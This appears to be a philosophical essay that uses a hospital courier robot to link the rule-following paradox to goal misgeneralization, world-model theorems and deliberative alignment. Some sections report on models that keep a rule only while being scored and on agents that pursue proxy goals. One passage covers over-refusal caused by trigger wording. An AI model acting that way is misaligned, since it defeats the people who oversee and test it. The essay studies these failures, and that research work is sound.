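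In 2020 Jared Warren offered a more elaborate account that focuses on mistakes. On his view, someone means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of non-sums to sums among her answers tends towards zero as she answers more questions. According to Reiland's *Rule-Following II* (2024), Warren deals with large numbers by building complex dispositions out of simple ones.

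The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who stably answers 125 might mean a function like quaddition and be stably mistaken. Warren could rule this out by requiring that she mean addition in normal situations, but that is what he set out to explain. Reiland reports another objection from Andrea Guardo, who asks why a person's clear-headed dispositions should determine what she means when her other dispositions do not.

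If Robot B drives into the wing after a cleaner takes down the tape, Warren's account would also suggest that the robot's boundary was the tape, an answer the hospital would not welcome. Taking down the tape doesn't interfere with the robot's camera or network, so the situation is still normal in Warren's sense.

Two other replies look beyond individual dispositions. Henry Jackman argues that all of a person's dispositions together determine what she means, so no single habit of error has to count as correct. David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, and that the best interpretation of a person assigns her the most natural properties that fit. For Lewis, someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quaddition is "worse by a disjunction".

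Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Wright adds that people usually know what they mean without working out which interpretation is simplest. More recently, James Shaw keeps Lewis's idea but replaces his metaphysics with the everyday notion of a regular, uniform continuation.

We could reasonably dismiss "stay out of the wing until next January" as unnatural or irregular. These criteria don't help much in choosing between the wing and the tape, because both boundaries are perfectly regular. The tape may even be simpler, since the robot can see it.

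Some philosophers also dispute the third objection. They accept that answers can be correct or incorrect but deny that meaning something creates an obligation. Reiland thinks that dispositions cannot guide a speaker or give her a reason for using a word as she does. However, most current dispositionalists want to explain what mental symbols represent, and he argues that such an explanation need not provide guidance. Even if he is right, dispositionalists still have to deal with finitude and error.

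### The hoverfly's rule

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) agreed with Kripke that dispositions cannot set a standard. She looked for the standard in history instead, as Sellars had when he explained the bee's dance by natural selection.

A male hoverfly hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He does not chase the female from behind but flies straight to a point where he can intercept her. If the image of a target is θ degrees off centre on his retina and moving across it at ω degrees per second, he makes a turn of

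θ − ω/10 ± 180 degrees.

For an image 60 degrees off centre moving at 100 degrees per second, this gives a turn of 130 degrees. The formula works because females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second, and males accelerate at a constant rate. Millikan thought it very unlikely that the fly calculates with any inner representation of this rule.

On her account, following the rule is nevertheless one of the fly's biological purposes. Something is a purpose of a mechanism if earlier mechanisms of its kind did it and this helps explain why such mechanisms still exist. Pumping blood is therefore a purpose of the heart, but making a sound is not. Male hoverflies have their turning mechanism because it made their ancestors turn according to the formula and so reach females.

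Millikan then constructed a hoverfly version of quaddition. Suppose no female's image had ever crossed a male's retina in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The "quoverfly rule" tells the male to follow the formula except in that range, where he should rest. This rule fits every past success, but the exception played no part in causing those successes. Similarly, a red fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because of the fur, and its colour is irrelevant.

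Even if all hoverflies had a blind spot for those speeds, so that the quoverfly rule described their dispositions perfectly, the original formula would still be their rule. A fly that stayed still in response to one of those speeds would be failing to follow it. A blind male has no disposition to follow the formula, but following it is still one of his purposes. Millikan's account therefore provides the standard Kripke demanded, one that behaviour can fail to meet.

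Learning can create new purposes. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid anything that tastes like soap, because its ancestors benefited from a mechanism for avoiding tastes linked to illness. "Do not eat what tastes like soap" becomes a rule for that rat, even if no rat has followed it before. Millikan thought that evolution and schooling together give people the purpose of adding when they see a plus sign, though she left the details to psychologists.

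Her answer, like Lewis's, relies on a distinction between real simplicity and artificial complexity. She acknowledged this and said she was not trying to defend the distinction. Her answer will not convince anyone who doubts that quaddition is objectively more complicated than addition.

A purpose does not ensure the behaviour that would fulfil it, which is a larger difficulty for anyone who has to rely on an agent. Male hoverflies dart after pebbles, distant birds and flying blocks of wood. A male that chases a bird follows the formula, which Millikan calls his proximal rule because it concerns the image on his retina, but he fails to follow his distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it", which concerns the world beyond. Millikan also pointed out that very few sperm reach an egg, although their tails are for reaching one.

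A learned rule can defeat the purpose behind it. If a rat eats corn and soon afterwards falls ill from an infection, it will learn to avoid corn, and it may then starve if it has no other food.

Millikan's account might make "turn away from red tape" Robot B's proximal rule and "stay out of the wing" its distal one. A robot that went in through an untaped door would then be failing at its purpose, which would justify calling the entry a mistake but would not help anyone predict it. One could object that the penalties depended only on the tape, so avoiding the tape is the whole explanation of the robot's training.

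### The coin at the end of the level

Machine-learning researchers can create this kind of ambiguity deliberately. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation that training includes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a network so that it earns more reward.

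In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was placed at random.

The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

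A success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In a replication that *CoinRun* (2023) describes, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Run to the end" could mean moving right or going to the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

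The training method also included a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Training with a single reward therefore produced two different proxies, one in the agent's behaviour and the other in the critic's estimates.

CoinRun is also a good test of Millikan's answer. The game rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, so the coin explains why training strengthened the agent's habits, and moving right was only a means of reaching it. By her standard, an agent that runs past the coin makes the same sort of mistake as a hoverfly that chases a bird. But someone who knew exactly what the game rewarded would have wrongly predicted that the agent would go to the coin.

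### How many exceptions training needs

The obvious remedy is to include some training cases in which the proxy fails. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. Moving the coin only a little can also help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

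Rare exceptions may not be enough, however. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose that scores on each level run from 0 to 1, and that pursuing the proxy lowers the agent's score in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best agent, so suppose it may stop at any agent whose average score is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere.

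The proof shows that this can happen, and it did happen in their experiments, where they trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training produced a mouse that went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When a dish usually lay with the cheese instead, it was enough to separate the two in 1% of the levels. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a percentage that is safe for one task will be safe for another.

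Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to make rare exceptions count for more. A second program searches for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between its score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. In theory, an agent that keeps its worst regret close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of levels.

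In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of levels were exceptions. The most powerful version, which knew the best possible score for every level, worked in all three games at every nonzero proportion tested, down to 0.001%. But in a game with keys and chests, one version that had to estimate the best possible score did worse than ordinary training. The method also requires correct rewards in the unusual cases and a program that can find or create such cases.

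The engineers could do the equivalent for Robot B by removing the tape during practice and penalising the robot for entering the wing. They would also need to give it another way to recognise the wing, because practice can't teach it a difference that its inputs don't contain.

### Simplicity, earlier training and chance

When several features fit the training data equally well, a network often relies on whichever is easiest to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined pictures in pairs. A handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the pair. The networks used only the digits, the simpler cue, and replacing the vehicles did not change their answers. The 2026 paper revisits this task and obtains networks that do use the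 vehicles by concentrating on the features its analysis ranks as most important.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this preference as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the data's description when that rule is used. A crude rule is short but leaves a lot unexplained. As the data grow, a longer and more accurate rule eventually shortens the description of the data by more than the rule's extra length. More data can therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature, though sometimes the complex feature is unreliable too. It seems to follow that more data will not move a network away from a shortcut that never fails in training, because the shortcut leaves nothing unexplained.

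It is hard to predict which cue will be easiest for a network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that shape usually mattered more in their mazes.

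Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, most of them in two stages with a different goal in each. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, running it 100 times per pair in mazes that contained both objects. The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and could then predict which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents often still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. If Robot B had once worked in a warehouse where red tape marked loading bays, its engineers would have to consider that too.

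Chance also affects which rule a network learns. To turn "The dog that can bark is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A network might instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, which would give "Can the dog that bark is hungry?" *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks on sentences for which both rules give the right answer, using 80 random starts for each mixture of training sentences. It then tested them on sentences for which the rules give different answers. With several of the mixtures, the networks' scores clustered near 0% and 100%. In one case, most of the six-layer networks learned the English rule perfectly, while a few with the same design and training data always used the wrong one.

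The training sentences affect which rule a network is likely to follow. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that sentences with clauses embedded in the middle favour the English rule, even though they fit the other rule too. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found that networks tended to follow the English rule when it was also the simpler account of the training data, and otherwise followed neither rule more than the other. But when networks with identical training can follow either rule, a test of one is poor evidence about another.

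Language models that refuse harmful requests can also pick up proxy cues. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that training on harmful requests teaches a model to react to harmless wording that happens to occur in them. The model may then refuse an innocent request with similar wording, much as Robot B would refuse to deliver linen to an open ward that is taped off. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of the problem to the stock refusal statement in the training answers.

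### A boundary that holds only during scoring

The boundary "stay out of the wing while being scored" is harder to rule out than the tape. Engineers can take the tape down during training, but they cannot train the robot on unscored trips, because rewarding or penalising it on a trip means scoring that trip. So no training case separates this boundary from the intended one.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small language model to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model played each character about half the time.

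The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model still had the ability to answer the B questions, but the rewards had made it play Alice every time.

In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on tasks from 2026 still did not improve its answers for 2027. Training a model further after its release might therefore not correct this pattern, since each round might fix only the period it covered.

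Barzdukas and colleagues put these patterns into the models deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like them. Their results show that reward can improve behaviour where it applies and make it worse elsewhere, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The conditions for it are plausible, however, because advanced language models can often tell a test from real use. Robot B could keep to a boundary between scored and unscored trips only if something in its inputs differed between them, such as an engineer with a clipboard in the corridor.

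## Whether reliable avoidance requires representing the boundary

Robot B's year of staying out of the closed wing left its boundary uncertain, and one diagnosis is that nothing in the robot stands for the wing itself. This suggests a general claim, that an agent can keep reliably to a boundary only if it represents what would count as crossing it. The argument for the claim runs as follows:

1. An agent avoids crossings reliably only if it avoids them in new situations as well as familiar ones.
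2. In an open setting, where new kinds of situation keep arising, crossings have no surface feature in common.
3. So a reliable agent in an open setting must contain something that tracks crossing itself.
4. A state that tracks crossing and steers the agent's actions is a representation of crossing.

It follows that a reliable agent in an open setting represents crossing.

A surface feature is something the agent's sensors can detect directly, such as the colour of the tape. A state tracks crossing if it is present when the action the agent is about to take would be a crossing, and absent otherwise. Robot B could enter the wing through a taped door, in the goods lift or through a gap builders have knocked in a wall. These routes look nothing alike and have only their destination in common.

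The first premise is close to a definition of reliability, but the other steps can be disputed. Supporters of the third step can appeal to several theorems that seem to show a successful agent must contain a model of its surroundings.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered regulators, which keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. Their examples include a hunter who has to hit a pheasant whatever angle it flies at, and the part of a cow's brain that keeps the cow's blood at a constant temperature.

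In their theorem, the world is in one of several states, the regulator makes a response, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

The theorem says that the simplest of the most successful regulators makes exactly one response to each state. The proof is short:

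1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. It could switch to always making the response whose outcome is already the more common one overall. The outcomes would then be less spread out, so the original regulator was not one of the most successful.
3. In any given state, therefore, all the responses of a most successful regulator lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them makes the regulator simpler and changes no outcome.

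*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two responses in one of the states produces one outcome five times in six and another once in six, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always chooses the better response in that state, the entropy falls to zero.

This is much less than the title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims. A regulator with one fixed response per state might respond the same way in every state, and it is hard to see what such a regulator models. The proof also assumes that the regulator responds directly to the true state of the world, so it does not show that the regulator must work out that state. Conant and Ashby pointed out that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, though they called such regulators unnecessarily complex.

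Their measure of success, low entropy of outcomes, is also a strange one for a boundary, because it depends only on how consistent the outcomes are. By this measure, a courier that entered the closed wing on every trip would be as good a regulator as one that never entered it.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repaired the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay forever within a set of acceptable states. They proved that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new sensory input.

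The result holds for every good regulator because very little is required to count as having a model. A doorstop keeps a door open, so an observer can interpret it as believing that the door is and will remain in an acceptable state. This belief never changes, because the doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue. They also hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a reliable courier to contain a state that tracks boundary crossings.

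### Agents that adapt to changes

Two later theorems are about more demanding kinds of success. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep making good decisions after their environment changes. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and how strongly, so it can predict the results of an intervention. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without first going through trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

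The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, and the decision does not alter any of the circumstances that determine how good the result is.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent decides well after any "local" change to any part of the environment, and after any random mixture of such changes. A local change sets or shifts one variable without regard to the others.

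The agent may know which change has occurred. If its decisions are always the best possible, in almost all such environments they determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the result. If they fall slightly short, they determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall as long as the shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well after such changes.

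The first assumption excludes the hospital's couriers, because each move a courier makes changes its location. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this assumption. The third assumption is very strong, since no real courier copes with every possible change to a hospital. An agent that copes with fewer changes would presumably need less causal knowledge.

### Agents that can reach many goals

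Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that act repeatedly. Here a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action, in a given state, leads to a given next state. The theorem assumes that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities do not change over time.
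- The agent can see the complete state, has at least two actions and does not choose at random.
- The agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals, where n is more than 1, including goals that offer a choice between sequences. Its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each probability P, with an error of at most

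√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lift door opens on 70% of a courier's calls, and an engineer who does not know this offers the courier a choice of two tasks. It can beep once and then call the lift 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can beep twice and then make the same 100 calls, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The best choice is to beep twice when k is 69 or less and once when k is 70 or more. By trying different values of k, the engineer can work out the 70% from the beeps alone.

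An imperfect courier may switch too early or too late, and the formula gives an upper limit on the resulting error in the estimate. Each task has 201 sub-goals, one for the beep and two for each call. If the courier's chance of success on goals of this size is always at least 90% of the best possible chance, the estimate is within about five percentage points of the true value.

That is good enough for ordinary doors but not for rare dangers. Suppose a faulty lift takes the courier into the closed wing once in a thousand rides. The formula then allows an error of about 3.3 in a thousand, so the theorem does not require the courier to distinguish this lift from one that never goes there. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may not need to learn about improbable transitions, although these may matter most for safety.

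The theorem also does not apply to agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues call a goal myopic if the agent has to achieve it with its very next action. They proved that an agent can be optimal at all such goals even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Some boundary-keeping is myopic. A robot standing at the wing's door only has to avoid going through it next. But a robot that calls a lift may be committing itself to a crossing half a minute later, and it has to be sensitive to what happens after its next move to avoid that.

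Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything. His proof requires δ to be below one half for agents that choose at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showed that good performance on average is enough, and that an agent with a limited view must remember enough to tell apart situations that call for different bets. He also stated that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Robot B's training, for example, never tested the difference between the wing and its proxy cue, the tape.

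These theorems only partly support the third step of the argument. They concern what an agent must know about the consequences of its actions, but an agent could know exactly which lifts lead to the closed wing and still have no tendency to avoid them.

Agents that refuse to cross also fall partly outside the 2025 theorem. The proof estimates how often a door leads into the wing by using goals that require the agent to try that door many times. A courier that refuses to try it whatever its instructions would fail at all those goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what it knows of that door. It may still know a good deal. In experiments with an artificial environment of 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. But these agents failed because their training was limited, not because they were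 keeping to a boundary.

### Extracting a model and finding one

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an outsider can extract a model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that learning to make those choices is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, but they add that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

A courier could work from a gigantic table listing the right move for every goal in every situation. An engineer could offer it bets about the lift and work out an accurate probability from its answers. Yet the courier would never calculate or look up that probability, and no entry in the table would stand for it. By the usual conditions for representation, the model would be available to the engineer without being a representation for the courier, much as a forester can read the rings in a tree stump but the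 tree cannot.

No real courier could store a table of that size for a large building. A capable agent must produce its choices more compactly, and a model of the building is an obvious way to do so. This is a good reason to expect real agents to represent a lot about their surroundings, but it depends on the limits of memory, not on the theorem.

Finding out whether an agent uses a model requires looking inside it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network uses a world model if its computation has two stages, the first producing a simplified state of the world from the input and the second producing the output from that state. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner turns a camera image into its position on a floor plan, and that position is enough to determine how it moves. They add conditions to rule out models that follow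 trivially from the network's data or task.

Their criterion covers representations of how things are, and they leave the effects of actions for later work. A courier could meet the criterion by representing its position without representing that the lift it is calling opens into the closed wing.

### Settings where crossings look alike

The second premise applies only to open settings, and an engineer can often close a setting, for example by limiting what the agent can do. A courier that runs on rails cannot enter a wing without rails. The chess program Leela's block on illegal moves works the same way.

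Another way is to give all the crossings a common feature. The hospital could put a radio beacon at every way into the wing, including the goods lift, and train the robot to turn back whenever it receives the signal. The robot would then be reliable without representing the wing, as long as the beacons worked and nobody opened a new way in. But the staff who install the beacons would have to represent the boundary themselves, because they need to know where the wing is and what counts as entering it.

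An agent might also use a patchwork of cues to avoid crossing the boundary in a fairly open setting. Suppose that training gives Robot B separate aversions to red tape, to the panel inside the goods lift and to builders' dust sheets. No feature is common to all crossings, and no single state in the robot tracks crossing, but each crossing triggers at least one of the aversions. This possibility leaves a gap between the second premise and the third. Some language models add using many rough rules of thumb, which shows that a patchwork can perform well. But a patchwork covers a new kind of crossing only by luck, so it helps less in more open settings.

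### Keeping a wide margin

An engineer can also replace the boundary with a simpler one well inside the permitted area. If the closed wing is on the third floor, the robot could avoid the whole third floor. It would then need to detect only which floor it was on, and this would rule out every route into the wing, including the gap in the wall.

Keeping a margin rules out some harmless actions. If the robot avoids the whole third floor to stay out of a wing that takes up a quarter of it, it can no longer deliver to the other three-quarters. A margin is worth keeping when crossings are very bad, the lost deliveries matter little and the simpler boundary is much easier to detect.

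The Arbital article *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes an extreme kind of margin for advanced AI systems. What it calls a limited system thinks and acts only in areas its programmers have approved. If someone unexpectedly gives the system an internet connection, it does nothing with it, because the internet is not on the list of approved areas. The system can do this without recognising what is dangerous about the internet, but it must recognise that the internet is not on the list, which may be hard if the list is vague or if the connection comes through something that is on it.

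Margins are easiest to find for boundaries in space. Suppose instead that a courier must not reveal who is a patient at the hospital. It could refuse to carry anything with a name on it, but then it could carry almost no blood samples. It might also still reveal a patient's identity by delivering a birthday cake to a particular room. A wide margin helps only if it includes every way of crossing the boundary, and someone has to understand what counts as crossing it to check this.

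### From tracking to representing

If the setting is open, the margin is narrow and something in the robot tracks boundary crossings, then according to the fourth premise that state is a representation, because it steers what the robot does. Ramsey's firing pin is a reason to doubt this, since it responds reliably to a trigger without representing it. A simple switch that tripped whenever the robot was about to enter the wing would meet the fourth premise's test, but many philosophers would not call it a representation.

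The objection has less force in an open setting. No simple switch could respond to the taped door, the lift and the gap in the wall, because what these have in common is a result that has not happened yet. To respond to all of them, the robot has to combine information about where it is, what it is about to do and where that action will take it. Other parts of the robot use the state that combines this information to choose a route, and the state can be wrong, for example if a lift has been rewired. The state therefore meets the conditions for representation that most philosophers accept.

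This still does not show that the robot represents a prohibition. Like Cummins's chess program, it could execute its rule without representing it. It would then represent which actions are crossings, and its construction would make it avoid them.

The argument therefore shows that, in an open setting with no safety margin and no one else controlling the ways across the boundary, a reliable agent must represent the consequences of its actions in enough detail to tell which ones would cross it. The agent need not represent those actions as forbidden, so the argument does not show that it must represent the rule. The agent also needs a dependable connection between its representation of consequences and its behavior, which none of the theorems establishes.

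### A thousand encounters

How dependable the connection has to be depends on how often the agent has an opportunity to cross. Suppose that a robot avoids crossing in 99.9% of encounters and that each encounter is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through 1,000 encounters without a crossing is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A robot that passes an off-limits wing 20 times a day would have 1,000 encounters with the boundary in 50 days. If encounters are independent and it avoids crossing in 99.9% of them, there is about a 63% chance that it crosses at least once in that time. For a 99% chance of no crossing, it would need to avoid crossing in about 99.999% of encounters. Reber's first participants judged letter strings correctly 79% of the time, and at that rate the chance of getting ten in a row right is only about 9%.

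Such high reliability is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a robot avoids crossing the boundary in at least 99.9% of encounters, engineers need about 3,000 independent test encounters with no crossings. The tests also have to resemble the encounters the robot will have in use.

Real encounters are seldom independent, because a trained disposition tends to fail whenever a particular circumstance arises. Suppose a robot never crosses while the tape is up and always crosses while it is down. If the tape has a 99.9% chance of staying up for all 1,000 encounters and a 0.1% chance of being down for all of them, the robot will cross either never or 1,000 times. This robot and one with an independent 0.1% chance of crossing at each encounter both average one crossing, but the hospital would need different precautions for them. Frequent inspections would limit the damage from the robot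 that depends on the tape, since someone could put the tape back up, but would do little to prevent the other robot's occasional slips.

The arithmetic also applies to agents that represent the boundary. A robot that recognises crossings 99.9% of the time, and enters whenever it fails to recognise one, has the same 37% chance. Representing the boundary helps only if it raises the success rate in each encounter or makes failures easier to predict. The other way to improve the odds is to have fewer encounters. A wide margin does this by keeping the robot away from the wing. It would also help if the agent rarely considered crossing.

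### Options that do not come up

Philosophers have described this sort of reliability in people. One shop assistant, alone with an open till, may be tempted to take some money but resist. Another may never consider taking it. If both are honest all year, the second seems more trustworthy, because the first had to resist temptation every day.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that a virtuous person's perception of what a situation requires silences reasons for acting otherwise. When a brave person sees that she must help someone, the danger does not count for her as a reason to stay away, so she does not weigh it against the need to help.

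Critics find this account of virtue too cold. Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, argues that doing the right thing can involve a real loss, and that a wise person recognises it. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* describes a compromise some philosophers prefer, in which the virtuous person, unlike the merely self-controlled one, has no conflicting motives, though she may still see reasons on the other side. Her lack of conflicting motives may be enough for someone who has to rely on her.

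Philosophers also disagree about what directs the virtuous person's attention. McDowell thought it was a capacity like perception. Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, argues that it is desire, which makes moral reasons stand out to her as food stands out to someone who is hungry. On either account, she notices morally relevant features of the situation. Liberti, in *Virtue and Continence*, describes a recent defence of McDowell by Denise Vigani, according to which the virtuous person represents the situation only as an occasion for virtue. On this view, silencing results from how she represents the situation, so it can hardly substitute for representing it.

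McDowell also denied that anyone could write down, as a set of rules, what a virtuous person knows. In his view, she recognises what kindness requires in each new case without deducing it from a principle. If he is right, she represents crossings but not a prohibition, since she can tell which actions would be wrong without having a statement of the rule they break.

Bernard Williams thought that in some situations people should not consult rules at all. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man's motive is that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". The man would be a better husband if he saved her without thinking about whether it was permissible. But he still has to recognise his wife and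 see that she is in danger.

Williams made a related point in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He imagined a man who says, in a discussion of how to deal with business rivals, that his group could of course have the rivals killed but should rule that out from the start. The man reaches the right conclusion, but most people would be uneasy that he considered killing them at all.

Harry Frankfurt used "unthinkable" differently, for an action that a person cannot bring herself to do and does not want to be able to do. In one of his examples, a mother decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the time comes that she cannot. She has thought about the action at length, so her will keeps her from crossing the boundary, not a gap in her deliberation. This kind of barrier could still work if a clever argument persuaded her that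 crossing was a good idea, whereas a habit of not considering the option might fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the safety of advanced AI, has proposed a design rule similar to Williams's second point. Under his non-adversarial principle, nobody should run an AI that is searching for ways to harm people or defeat its own safety measures, even if they expect the search to fail, because it may cover possibilities its designers never imagined. Arbital describes two ways to follow the principle. Designers can give the system aims that make it safe for it to think about these subjects, such as wanting its shutdown button to work, or they can keep it from thinking about them at all. Barriers such as a lever that cuts the power are then only a last resort.

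The principle restricts only what a system searches for and leaves open what it represents. A system whose goals include a working shutdown button has to represent the button. A system that avoids a subject also needs some way to tell when a new problem falls under that subject, so the second option doesn't favour ignorance as much as it may seem to.

A decent shop assistant who never considers stealing can still recognise theft when a colleague pockets a banknote. If the manager suggests a new way of rounding up customers' bills, she can see that this is also stealing, although it looks nothing like taking money from the till. Someone who never considered stealing because she had no idea of theft might be just as honest with the till but go along with the rounding.

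Engineers could build Robot A to work in a similar way. At present its planner considers routes through the closed wing and rejects them. The engineers could instead give the planner a copy of the map without the wing, so that it would never consider those routes. But a second program would have to keep the full map, both to make the copy and to update it when builders knock a gap in the wall. If the engineers deleted the wing from every map, the planner would still never plan a route there, but a robot that rolled through the gap by accident could not recognise where it was.

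## Language models trained by example and models taught the rule

Engineers can train Robot B only by rewarding and penalising what it does, because its network takes in camera images and cannot read. A language model can read, so its developers can teach it the rule in words and explain what the rule is for, as well as show it examples of permitted behaviour. Several experiments since 2024 have compared these approaches, mostly with rules against deceiving people or helping them do harm.

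### Teaching a model its policy

Developers write policies about which requests a model should refuse, but with the usual training methods the model never sees them. People or other models judge sample answers, and training rewards the answers they approve. The model has to work out the boundary from these examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy itself to a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers:

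1. Train the model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. Give it requests that raise safety issues, each with the relevant part of the policy in its instructions. Its chains of thought will then refer to the policy. A grader that can see the policy filters out poor answers.
3. Delete the policy from the instructions and train the model on the remaining chains of thought and answers. To reproduce them, the model now has to recall the policy for itself.
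4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same grader to set the rewards.

OpenAI's o1, a model trained this way, resisted tricks better than the earlier GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. In one example, a user sent a coded request for a payment method the police could not trace. The model decoded the message, recalled the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. But comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of teaching the policy, because o1 also reasoned before answering and GPT-4o did not.

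A model can learn to write a chain of thought that cites a policy, much as Robot A consults its written prohibition, without that reasoning always controlling its answer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small open models on safety reasoning written by other, mostly larger models. The small models learned to reason in this style but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, the models answered safely more than half the time on many of the requests they had first answered unsafely.

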